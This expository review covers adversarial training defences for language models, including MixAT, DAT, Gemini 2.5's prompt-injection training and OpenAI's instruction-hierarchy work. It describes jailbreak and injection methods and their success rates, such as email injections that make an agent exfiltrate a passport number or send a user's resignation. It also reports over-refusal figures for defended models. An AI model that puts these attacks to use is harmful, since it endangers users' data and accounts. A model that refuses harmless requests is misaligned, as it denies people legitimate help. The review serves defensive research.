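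Across three language models and six well-known families of jailbreak, attack success rates were mostly below 5%. The paper also finds that the simulated attacks covered more of the range of activations produced by real jailbreaks as training progressed. Measuring this coverage tests the central assumption more directly than success rates alone, because it checks whether the simulated attacks resemble real ones inside the model. But researchers can measure coverage only for jailbreaks they already have, and an attacker who knows about the steering mechanism can look for activations that it fails to correct.

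## Mixing text attacks with embedding perturbations

Embedding perturbations take little compute, but each one stays close to a plainly worded harmful request. Rewriting the request as text moves it much further from the original, but a developer can only produce a limited number of rewrites. The developer can easily combine the two approaches by rewriting the request and then perturbing the embeddings of the new wording.

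In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) trained some models this way and others on each component separately. Their experiments are the most direct controlled test of whether training on a mixture of attacks protects against other attacks.

### Perturbations centred on a paraphrase

The text attacks in MixAT are persuasion paraphrases (PAP). A language model rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 fixed persuasion strategies. For example, a request for help with damaging a database might become a question from someone who wants to protect one. The strategies need no feedback from the target model, so the paraphrases are rule-written attacks. Generating them costs less than a dollar for a whole training run.

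Let $R(x)$ be the set of paraphrases of a request $x$, and $E(x')$ the embeddings of a paraphrase $x'$. MixAT trains against perturbations centred on the paraphrases:

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\{E(x')+\delta:\ x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

The mixing parameter $\alpha$ is the probability that a training batch contains perturbed paraphrases rather than perturbed plain requests. Its default is 0.5. The rest of the method follows CAT, which perturbs only plain requests.

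A variant called DualAT uses the same two ingredients but alternates between them. Its batches contain unperturbed paraphrases with probability $\alpha$ and perturbed plain requests otherwise:

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{DualAT}}(x)=\{E(x'):\ x'\in R(x)\}\ \cup\ \{E(x)+\delta:\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

At $\alpha=0$, DualAT and MixAT are both the same as CAT. At $\alpha=1$, DualAT trains only on paraphrases and MixAT only on perturbed paraphrases, so comparing them at this setting isolates the effect of the perturbations.

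### Training on one kind of attack leaves the other open

Dékány and colleagues tested each model on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. They tried every request in plain form and with six attacks, including a collection of jailbreaks written by real users. The table gives the ASRs on Zephyr-7B. The CAT row comes from a run with $\alpha=0$ and the same short training schedule as MixAT.

| Training | Plain | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG | User jailbreaks | At least one |
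|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 85% | 87.5% | 85% | 97.5% | 90% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 7.5% | 65% | 15% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0% | 45% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 0% | 47.5% | 30% | 25% | 0% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 75% |
| Paraphrases alone | 17.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 15% | 2.5% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 15% | 0% | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% |
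| MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 5% | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

GCG never succeeded against R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, but PAP succeeded on 65% of requests. Training on paraphrases alone had the opposite result, with PAP succeeding on 2.5% of requests and GCG on 55%. An attacker who can try every attack succeeds on 77.5% of requests against either model, although the seven separate attack success rates against R2D2 average only 21%.

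Combining text attacks with embedding perturbations reduced the at-least-one ASR to 22.5% with DualAT and 15% with MixAT. MixAT failed on six requests, each time against GCG or user jailbreaks. Dékány and colleagues then replaced some of the training batches, so that 10% contained perturbed GCG suffixes, 45% perturbed paraphrases and 45% perturbed plain requests. This version, which trains on both rule-written and optimised text, had an at-least-one ASR of 7.5%. However, training on one GPU took 16 hours instead of about two hours, even though each GCG search ran for 100 steps, compared with 500 in the tests.

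Some of these attacks were closer to the training attacks than others. The PAP test applied the training strategies to new requests, so it was "unseen" only in the weakest sense. PAIR and TAP use searches that were absent from training, but their prompts can look much like PAP's. In one example from the paper, the PAP, PAIR and TAP versions of a request all present it as legitimate security work. GCG's near-gibberish suffixes are less like paraphrases, and MixAT did no better than CAT against them, at 12.5% for both. Much of the improvement in the at-least-one ASR therefore comes from covering two known weaknesses at once. The mixture also beat each of its components on PAIR and TAP. This is better evidence that combining them helps, though the mixture beat paraphrases alone by only six requests on PAIR and two on TAP.

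Using perturbed paraphrases in just a tenth of the batches cut the at-least-one ASR from 75% to 22.5%. Across nine values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9, this ASR averaged 14% for MixAT and 38% for DualAT, and MixAT's was lower at eight of the nine. This is more convincing than the single comparison at $\alpha=0.5$, where the two methods differed by three requests.

The two runs at $\alpha=1$ are probably the most informative. Both used only paraphrases, but perturbing their embeddings reduced the at-least-one ASR from 77.5% to 12.5%. GCG's success rate fell from 55% to 2.5%, and that of user jailbreaks fell from 57.5% to 10%. Perturbation barely changed how often the model answered the harmless requests in XSTest (93.6%, compared with 94.0% without it). A numerical search around rule-written attacks takes little compute and can evidently protect against attacks that the rules do not cover.

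### Results on other models

Dékány and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more models. The ASRs in this table are at-least-one rates. The last two columns give the share of harmless XSTest requests that each model answered before and after MixAT. The CAT models here trained for 760 updates and the MixAT models for 300.

| Model | Undefended | CAT | Paraphrases alone | MixAT | XSTest before | XSTest after |
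|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15% | 98.8% | 74.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 95% | 100% | 52.5% | 99.2% | 55.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% | 98.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 100% | 82.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% | 94.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% | 99.2% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% | 98.8% | 47.2% |

MixAT had the lowest at-least-one attack success rate on every model, usually by a wide margin. But the abstract's claim that this rate is below 20% holds for only four of the six models. Mistral-7B remained vulnerable on more than half the requests, mostly because of GCG, which succeeded on 40%. On Llama3-8B, adding GCG suffixes to the training mixture lowered the rate from 25% to 15%.

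Training on rule-written attacks alone can fail badly, as it did with Qwen2.5-32B. After the model was trained only on paraphrases, at least one attack still succeeded for every request, and AutoDAN's success rate rose from 17.5% to 55%. PAP, the attack used in training, still succeeded 35% of the time. When the model was trained with MixAT instead, PAP, TAP and AutoDAN never succeeded, while PAIR succeeded on one request and GCG on three.

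On Llama3-8B, mixing in paraphrases may have weakened the defence against some attacks. GCG succeeded on 22.5% of requests against MixAT and 7.5% against CAT. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance succeeded 94% of the time on the undefended model, 8% on MixAT and 0% on CAT. CAT's longer training could explain both differences. They also resemble the conflict between robustness to different kinds of perturbation in image classifiers.

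MixAT's closest competitor on Llama3-8B was a model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained with perturbations to its hidden activations and then released. Its at-least-one ASR was 40%, and GCG never succeeded against it. It answered 63.6% of XSTest requests, compared with 40% for MixAT, so a developer who worries about over-refusal might reasonably prefer it. But when Dékány and colleagues trained their own version with the public code, the at-least-one ASR was 67.5%.

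### Fixed attacks and in-loop training

MixAT normally recomputes its attacks against the current model. Dékány and colleagues tested whether this matters by also training models on attacks generated once, on the original model. They report that the at-least-one ASR rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama3-8B. The paraphrases don't depend on the target model, so the increase probably comes from the embedding perturbations going out of date.

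Some figures in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its tables. The main table gives 15% for MixAT on Zephyr, but the text gives 12.5%. The lower figure probably leaves out user jailbreaks, because another table without that column gives 12.5% for the same attack results. For Llama3-8B with fixed attacks, the text gives 52.5% and the table 55%. Each difference is one request out of 40 and does not affect the conclusion.

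In-loop training had a larger advantage over fixed attacks on Llama3-8B than on Zephyr. On Llama3-8B, PAIR's ASR was 2.5% with in-loop training and 30% with fixed attacks, GCG's was 22.5% and 40%, and that of user jailbreaks was 0% and 25%. However, the model trained on fixed attacks also answered more harmless XSTest requests (56%, compared with 40%), so part of the advantage of in-loop training may come from refusing more often. On Zephyr, the two versions answered almost the same share of harmless requests, but the difference in robustness was only four or five requests.

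The Zephyr model trained with fixed attacks was still far more robust than the one trained on unperturbed paraphrases. A developer who prepares the attacks in advance therefore keeps much of the benefit on Zephyr, but loses a large part of it on Llama3-8B.

### The cost in harmless requests

MixAT barely changed scores on the usual tests of knowledge. On MMLU, Zephyr's score went from 56.2% to 55.8% and Llama3-8B's from 60.8% to 59.1%. Llama3-8B's MT-Bench score fell further, from 73.3% to 55.6%. The model also refused many more harmless requests, answering 98% of those in XSTest before MixAT and 40% after. Some of its robustness may therefore come from refusing indiscriminately.

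It is hard to estimate how much over-refusal the training causes in Zephyr, because the results vary with the random seed. Three runs that differed only in seed answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of XSTest. All three had an at-least-one ASR of 12.5% (without the user jailbreaks), so the model that refused least was as robust as the one that refused most. This suggests that over-refusal may be partly avoidable. The run on perturbed paraphrases alone, which answered 93.6%, is also some evidence for this.

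One possible reason is that XSTest consists of short questions that differ from harmful ones by a few words. Perturbing a plain harmful request could easily bring it close to those questions, whereas a long paraphrase starts further away. But the XSTest score varied erratically with $\alpha$ (86.4% at $\alpha=0.8$ and 53.6% at 0.9), so a single run at 1.0 does not establish this explanation.

Developers can also adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. MixAT leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. Multiplying the adapter by a number below 1 weakens the defence and restores some usefulness. Dékány and colleagues found that multipliers between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness on Zephyr with little loss of usefulness.

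### Forty requests and standard attacks

As in the CAPO tests, using 40 requests leaves a wide margin of error. For an attack that fails on all 40, the two-sided 95% interval for the success rate extends to about 9% (the 7% given for CAPO is the one-sided limit). For MixAT's at-least-one ASR of 15% on Zephyr, the interval is roughly 6% to 30%.

A larger test suggests that the zeros in the table were partly luck. On 240 requests, the plain request, PAP, TAP, PAIR and AutoDAN together succeeded on 6.7% against MixAT, compared with none of the original 40. The same attacks succeeded on 56.2% against CAT, so MixAT's lead over CAT looks secure. The test left out GCG because it would have taken six days on one GPU for each model.

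The attacks are also random. When Dékány and colleagues ran them three times against the same CAT model, the at-least-one ASR was 70%, 40% and 55%. For MixAT, it ranged only from 12.5% to 17.5%. Numerical precision also affected the results. The main results are for models that store each weight in four bits to save memory. A Zephyr model trained and tested at full precision had an at-least-one ASR of 22.5%, compared with 15% for the four-bit version.

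Nobody appears to have published an attack designed specifically for MixAT. GCG, PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN all searched against the defended model, but in their standard form. Searching against the defended model still made GCG more successful. GCG suffixes computed on the undefended Zephyr never worked against MixAT, while those computed on the defended model worked 12.5% of the time. On Llama3-8B, suffixes computed on three Zephyr models also never worked, while those computed on the MixAT version worked 22.5% of the time. Testing only with suffixes computed on other models would have made MixAT look immune to GCG. Dékány and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training remains vulnerable to adaptive attackers with new strategies.

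### Distributional Adversarial Training

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) independently tested the released MixAT models that had been trained on both paraphrases and GCG suffixes. An attack called inpainting, which was not adapted to MixAT, succeeded on 77% of requests against the Llama3-8B model and 75% against the Qwen2.5-14B model. Dékány and colleagues had reported at-least-one ASRs of 15% and 5% for the same models.

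Inpainting uses a diffusion language model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a passage, whereas an ordinary language model can only continue text from left to right. The attacker supplies the harmful answer, and the diffusion model fills in a prompt that might plausibly have come before it. These prompts often work on several different models, unlike GCG suffixes, which tend to exploit one model's peculiarities.

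The comparison with the earlier figures isn't exact, because Hu and colleagues used 100 requests from another benchmark and a different automatic judge. Their inpainting attack also drew on 1,024 prompts and counted as successful if any candidate worked. But repeated attempts alone do not explain the result, since sampling 1,000 answers to the plain request succeeded on at most 1% of requests against either MixAT model.

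Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT fails here because its training relies on model-specific attacks such as GCG. This is at best a partial explanation, because GCG suffixes made up only 10% of the training batches. Another 45% were paraphrases, which are readable text generated without the target's gradients. Training on one source of natural-sounding prompts apparently did not make the model robust to another.

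Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) adds prompts written by a diffusion model to the training data. For each of 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, the developer fixes a harmful answer and has the diffusion model write 1,000 prompts for that answer. The developer then runs them all on the target model, scores the responses and keeps the 16 most effective prompts. The developer uses the target's responses to select prompts but not to revise them, so the data fall somewhere between rule-written and optimised attacks.

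Training then perturbs the embeddings of the selected prompts, as in CAT. With $y_l$ for the harmful answer, $y_w$ for the refusal and $p_{\text{diff}}$ for the diffusion model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAT}}=\mathbb{E}_{y_l,\ x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y_l)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_\theta(y_w\mid E(x)+\delta)}\Big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

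The last term penalises changes to the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations. Hu and colleagues set no practical limit on the size of $\delta$. They control the attack's strength through the number of search steps, using 20 for Llama3-8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B.

The reasoning behind DAT separates two sources of error. Training may fail to find the worst perturbation of each prompt, or it may start from prompts that represent real language poorly. CAT addresses only the perturbations. Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the error from unrepresentative prompts. Suppose the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and let $\tau$ be the average total variation distance between the prompts that the diffusion model writes for a harmful answer and those that precede it in real language. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Then the expected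 losses under the two distributions satisfy

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{real}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\tau$$

If $\tau$ were 0.1, the two could differ by at most a tenth of the loss's full range. But Hu and colleagues did not measure $\tau$, and keeping only the most effective prompts changes the distribution the theorem applies to. The bound also concerns the average prompt, not the worst case.

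The table gives the ASRs on Llama3-8B. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of a request with randomly scrambled words, altered capitals or changed characters.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain, resampled | Inpainting | At least one | XSTest answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
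| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts alone | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The ablation shows the same pattern as on Zephyr. Training on diffusion-written prompts alone reduced inpainting to 23% but left Best-of-N at 88%. CAT stopped Best-of-N but not inpainting. DAT, which combines the two, had an at-least-one ASR of 36%, less than half that of MixAT with GCG. The difference was larger on Qwen2.5-14B, at 18% compared with 75%.

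This advantage comes entirely from inpainting, the attack that DAT trained on, though the test requests were new. Without inpainting, the at-least-one ASR of MixAT with GCG on Llama3-8B could be at most 10%, the sum of its other four rates, and DAT's would be at least 8%. So DAT closes a serious gap that MixAT left open, but the results don't show that it resists unseen attacks better than MixAT does. Testing that would require an attack that neither method had trained on.

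DAT also increases over-refusal. The share of XSTest requests answered fell from 66.0% to 46.4% on Llama3-8B, about the same as with CAT, and from 74.8% to 46.4% on Qwen2.5-14B. The undefended Llama3-8B answered 98% in Dékány and colleagues' test, so the two groups evidently scored XSTest differently. Circuit Breakers kept a high score, but Hu and colleagues note that its training data included XSTest.

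More diffusion-written prompts helped only if they were effective and, as with StruQ's training examples, the kind of example mattered more than the number. In a separate experiment, going from one prompt per behaviour to 16 reduced the inpainting ASR on Llama3-8B from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts instead, the ASR was 61%, worse than with a single effective prompt.

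### Past-tense and translated requests

Hu and colleagues motivate DAT by pointing out that a trained model that withstands an optimised attack may still answer a harmful request if the user puts it in the past tense or translates it into a less common language. They did not test DAT on either kind of request. Some improvement on past-tense requests is plausible, because DAT succeeded against inpainting and a diffusion model could produce past-tense requests, which are ordinary prose. Improvement on translated requests is more doubtful, because the training prompts would include other languages only if the diffusion model wrote in them.

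There is some evidence that adversarial training can make translation attacks more effective. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) uses a task in which the model must never say "purple". Ordinary fine-tuning on English examples also taught the model to avoid the French word "violet" when the questions were in French. Further training on one attack weakened this effect, even though the training data still included natural prompts. The task is far simpler than refusing harmful requests, but translation also became more effective against the CHASE defender on one benchmark.

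## Adversarial fine-tuning of deployed models

Researchers ran most of the experiments so far on open models that they had trained themselves, and making these models robust often made them much less useful. A company whose assistant serves millions of people can hardly release a model that refuses many harmless requests. But it has more computing power than most researchers, full access to its own model, and reports of real attacks on its products. Google and OpenAI train released models on attacks, and most of what they have published about this training concerns prompt injection.

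### How Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of Gemini 2.5 step by step. In the paper's main scenario, Gemini is an agent that can call software functions, and the conversation already contains private information, such as the user's passport number. The user then asks Gemini to summarise the latest email or a calendar invitation, and the retrieved text contains an injection. The attack succeeds only if Gemini then makes a valid function call that sends the private information to the attacker.

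The attacker knows neither the private information nor the earlier conversation, so a single injection has to work in many conversations. Let $u$ be the conversation and the user's request, $d$ the private information and $M(u,d,x)$ the model's output when the retrieved text contains injection $x$. The attacker looks for

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[A\big(M(u,d,x),\,d\big)\big]$$

where $A$ is 1 if the output sends $d$ to the attacker and 0 otherwise. Since real conversations are hidden from the attacker, the search runs on invented ones and relies on the result carrying over.

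To build the training data, Shi and colleagues first generated a large set of realistic conversations. These varied in the tools Gemini used, the topics discussed earlier and the kind of private information at stake.

They then searched for injections that worked in these conversations, using three optimisers. TAP needs only the target's output, while Beam Search and Actor-Critic also use the probability that the target will make the function call the attacker wants. Beam Search starts from a plain injection, adds random tokens and keeps those that raise this probability, so its results look partly like gibberish. In Actor-Critic, one language model writes injections and another suggests improvements.

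Each optimiser produces only a handful of successful injections per run, so a fourth method, Linear Generation, uses them to build a large dataset. It shows a language model some earlier successes and asks for new injections built around a different cover story, taken from a list of dozens of scenarios. It then tests the new injections on the target and adds the best to the collection. This produced many thousands of injections in varied styles. Unlike the data for StruQ and Meta SecAlign, the Gemini data therefore combine optimisation with rule-like variation.

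The last step was to find a good answer to each successful injection. Shi and colleagues added a warning at the end of the prompt that told the model not to expose private information, and kept the answers in which the attack then failed. Another model, given only the user's request and the answer, filtered out answers that still followed the injection, leaving those that completed the user's actual task. Shi and colleagues wanted these answers to stay close to what the model would normally write, to limit loss of quality. Chen and colleagues used the model's own answers in Meta SecAlign for a similar reason.

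Gemini 2.5 was then trained on these pairs with supervised fine-tuning. It was also trained adversarially with reinforcement learning, which needs no prepared answers because it scores the answers the model produces during training.

To test whether the model had learned more than a few particular functions, Shi and colleagues trained it on some tools, including email, and tested it on others, including the calendar. The test conversations and the private details in them were also new.

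### Results on the email and calendar tools

Shi and colleagues ran the three optimisers again on Gemini 2.5, so the attacks were adapted to the trained model. No defences outside the model were active. They took the best injection from each optimiser and measured its ASR as the share of held-out conversations in which it extracted a passport number. The table also shows how many times each optimiser queried the model to find it. Both models are the smaller Flash versions.

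| Tool | Attack | ASR, Gemini 2.0 | ASR, Gemini 2.5 | Queries, Gemini 2.0 | Queries, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 2,700 | 2,160 |
| Email (in training) | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 540 | 1,560 |
| Email (in training) | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 12,519 | 12,519 |
| Calendar (held out) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% | 4,320 | 2,160 |
| Calendar (held out) | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | 16,740 | 12,480 |
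| Calendar (held out) | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% | 125,188 | no success |

Shi and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell by about 47% on average. This figure is in percentage points. The average rate fell from 89% to 42%, a relative reduction of slightly more than half. The average fall was also 47 points for each tool, which looks like complete generalisation from email to the calendar.

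The effect of training varied widely between attacks, which the averages do not show. On the calendar tool, Beam Search went from almost always succeeding to never succeeding, while TAP still worked 94.6% of the time. Against an attacker who can choose the method, and would therefore use TAP, training lowered the ASR by 46 points on the email tool but only 5 on the calendar tool. TAP also needed only half as many queries as before to find its best calendar injection. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash at less than $10.

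Even the zero for Beam Search may overstate the model's robustness. When Shi and colleagues tested other defences, injections optimised on the undefended model sometimes worked better than those optimised on the defended one. They suspect that some defences give the optimiser a poor signal without removing the weakness. The same could have happened here, as it did with image classifiers after one-step training.

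Before these adaptive attacks, Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 on a static set of 1,799 prompts. The injections had been optimised against Gemini 2.0, and the prompts involved five tools that were absent from the adversarial training. The ASR was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They write that without the adaptive tests, they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

A likely reason TAP did so much better on the calendar is that it searched for weaknesses of the new model, whereas the static injections exploited those of the old one. Unfamiliar tools cannot explain the difference, because the tools were new to the model in the static test too. The two tests also measure success differently, since the static figure covers a whole collection of prompts, while the adaptive figures are for the best injection each optimiser found.

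Neither test isolates the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. The true effect could be larger than the table shows. From early 2024, Shi and colleagues noticed that more capable versions of Gemini were no more robust, and that versions better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. They think the greater capability of Gemini 2.5 partly offset the benefit of the training, especially against TAP and Actor-Critic, which write injections in ordinary language.

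The study provides much less evidence about new families of attack. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same three algorithms to generate training attacks and to test the model. The calendar results therefore involve a new tool and newly generated attacks, but a method already used in training. They write that adversarial training may give some protection against other attacks, but that nobody can quantify this protection while those attacks are unknown. The attacks were also fairly simple. Each tried to trigger one extra function call, whereas a real attacker might chain several.

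Google DeepMind's public summary, *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), more optimistically presents the training as enabling the model to handle injections that evolve as part of adaptive attacks. The TAP result on the calendar tool contradicts any strong version of that claim. The summary does acknowledge that no model is completely immune and that determined attackers may find new weaknesses.

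### Usefulness, and a warning in the prompt

Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general usefulness from adversarial training. At launch, the trained Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between models' answers, which put it level with other leading models. They offer this as a counterexample to the belief that adversarial training always makes a model worse.

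The leaderboard result is good evidence that a developer can include adversarial training and still release a competitive product. It is weaker evidence that the training did not make the model worse, since the leaderboard has no version of Gemini 2.5 trained without the adversarial data for comparison. People who vote on ordinary chats also seldom test cases where an over-cautious agent would fail, such as an email containing instructions that the user wants carried out.

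The same study shows how much a defence outside the model can add. The warning that had helped to produce the training answers can also stay in the prompt when the model is in use. On the calendar tool, TAP's ASR with and without it was as follows:

| Model | No warning | With warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

Combining fine-tuning with the warning gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR), but the warning accounts for most of the reduction. This is surprising because the fine-tuning was meant to teach the model to answer as if it had read the warning. It partly succeeded on the email tool, but the model still needed the actual warning on the calendar tool.

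The warning is an instruction not to reveal private information, but users sometimes want an assistant to reveal it, for instance by sending a passport number to an airline. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning works better against their simple one-step attacks than it would against more complex ones.

### IH-Challenge: searching for attacks during training

Fine-tuning changes the model, so injections found beforehand can become outdated, as MixAT's experiments with fixed attacks showed. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at OpenAI that searches for new attacks against the current model throughout training. Nasr, whose attacks broke StruQ and Meta SecAlign, worked on both this study and the Gemini one.

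They aim to teach an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the sources a model should obey. The system message from the model's provider comes first, followed by the developer of the application, the user and the output of tools. This ranking covers both jailbreaks, in which the user's instructions conflict with the provider's, and prompt injections, in which instructions in a tool's output conflict with the user's.

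Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy as a shrinking set of acceptable answers. Start with $\mathcal{B}_0$, the set of all possible answers, and let $\mathcal{C}_i$ be the answers that satisfy the instructions from the $i$th source, in order of rank. Then

$$\mathcal{B}_i=\begin{cases}\mathcal{B}_{i-1}\cap\mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this set is not empty}\\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

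Suppose the system message requires every answer to be valid JSON, a structured data format. If the user asks for the capital of France, the model can satisfy both the system message and the user by answering in JSON. If the user asks for plain text instead of JSON, no answer can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the user's formatting instruction and answer in JSON.

Each training task has a high-ranking instruction (such as never to reveal a certain PIN), an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that checks whether the answer obeys the high-ranking instruction. The tasks are deliberately easy apart from the conflict between instructions, so that a failure shows a problem with following the hierarchy and not with doing the task. Unlike self-play, this training does not need a fallible judge model, because the program checks the answers.

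The attacker is a language model without safety training. It writes a message for the empty slot, tests it on the current version of the defender, checks whether the program passed the answer, and revises the message until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out. Reinforcement learning then rewards the defender for answers that pass. The attacker is not trained during this process, but its attacks get harder because it adjusts each one to the improved defender.

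One group of tasks guards against over-refusal: the attacker rewrites a harmless request to look forbidden, and the defender fails if it refuses. Leaving these tasks out raised average robustness on the hierarchy tests from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered the average over-refusal score (higher is better) from 95.0% to 83.1%. Helpfulness on a separate set of safety-related conversations also fell, from 77.3% to 61.3%.

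Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way to produce GPT-5-Mini-R, an internal research model. Their results therefore show what the method can do, but not how well any released product resists attack.

Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The gains extended to three sets of held-out attacks on the same kinds of task. One set used fake system messages, another came from a language model trained to write attacks, and the third was written by people in an earlier campaign. All three were static tests. The held-out prompts were new, but the model may have already seen some of their tactics, because the attacker in training was free to try any strategy and may well have used fake system messages too.

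Robustness improved on most tests outside the training distribution, but by varying amounts. On a static set of prompt injections like those OpenAI had found against its browser agent, it rose from 44% to 100%. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, it rose only from 88% to 91%. Robustness to conflicts between users and developers rose from 83% to 95%, but robustness to conflicts between the developer and the system message stayed at 86%.

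A test with human attackers is more informative. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 people and paid bounties for successful attacks. For most tasks, 17 people competed for a $510 pot, which went to whoever succeeded. The test was adaptive, since they could revise their attacks as often as they liked, and they had played no part in training.

| Model | Average attempts per person and task | Success per person and task | Success per attempt |
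|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with output monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Training cut the success rate by about two-thirds even though people tried harder against the trained model. Few studies of adversarial training have comparable evidence of robustness to unseen attacks. But the tasks came from the same 19 types used in training, so only the attacks were new. The table also counts each person separately, and with around 17 people attacking the same task, the share of tasks that at least one of them broke could be much higher than 11.7%.

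Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT-5, with its safeguards removed, to attack GPT-5-Mini-R, whose weights were frozen. The attack success rate started low but rose steadily as the attacker trained for longer. The output monitor, which used the defender model again to check each answer for violations, slowed this rise considerably.

The training made the model slightly less useful. Its scores on difficult science and mathematics questions did not fall, but its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chats fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how well users like its style fell from 46% to 40%. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists these figures under the heading "No capability regressions", which understates the two declines. It also claims that the improvements generalise to new attacks and new situations.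 The human test supports this for new attacks on familiar tasks, but the evidence for new situations comes mainly from static tests.

### Retraining on newly found attacks

All of these methods are meant to prepare the model before anyone attacks it. The alternative is to accept that some attacks will work at first, and to retrain the model soon after someone notices them so that they stop working.

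Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this idea for jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. After the developer sees a few examples of a new jailbreak strategy, a language model writes many similar ones, a step called proliferation. The developer then updates a defence on the enlarged set. The best of the five methods tested trained a classifier that screens prompts before they reach the main model. With one example of each strategy, it reduced the ASR more than 240-fold on further jailbreaks from the same distribution and more than 15-fold on an out-of-distribution set.

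If jailbreaks worked 60% of the time, a 240-fold reduction would lower the ASR to 0.25%, and a 15-fold reduction would lower it to 4%. Attacks unlike the observed examples would therefore succeed 16 times as often as close variants. One example is evidently enough to block near copies, but protection weakens as attacks become less similar.

Retraining a classifier is quicker than retraining the main model and leaves that model's answers unchanged, although the classifier may block harmless prompts. But retraining helps only after somebody has noticed the attack, and by then a user's private email may already have reached a stranger.

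OpenAI tries to shorten this delay by finding the attacks itself. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company protects its Atlas browser agent, which can read web pages, click and type for a user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker sends an injection to a simulator, which shows how the browser agent would respond, and can revise the injection several times before submitting a final version. It also has access to the agent's private reasoning, which gives it an advantage over outside attackers.

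The attacks it found were more elaborate than a single unwanted function call, and some led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one, the attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI also reports strategies that had not appeared in its tests with human attackers or in outside reports.

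OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. By December 2025, it had released one such version to all Atlas users. It also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the prompt, and feeds techniques seen in real attacks into the same process. OpenAI published no success rates from before or after this training, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped or whether it also helped against attacks the automated attacker had missed. The company expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

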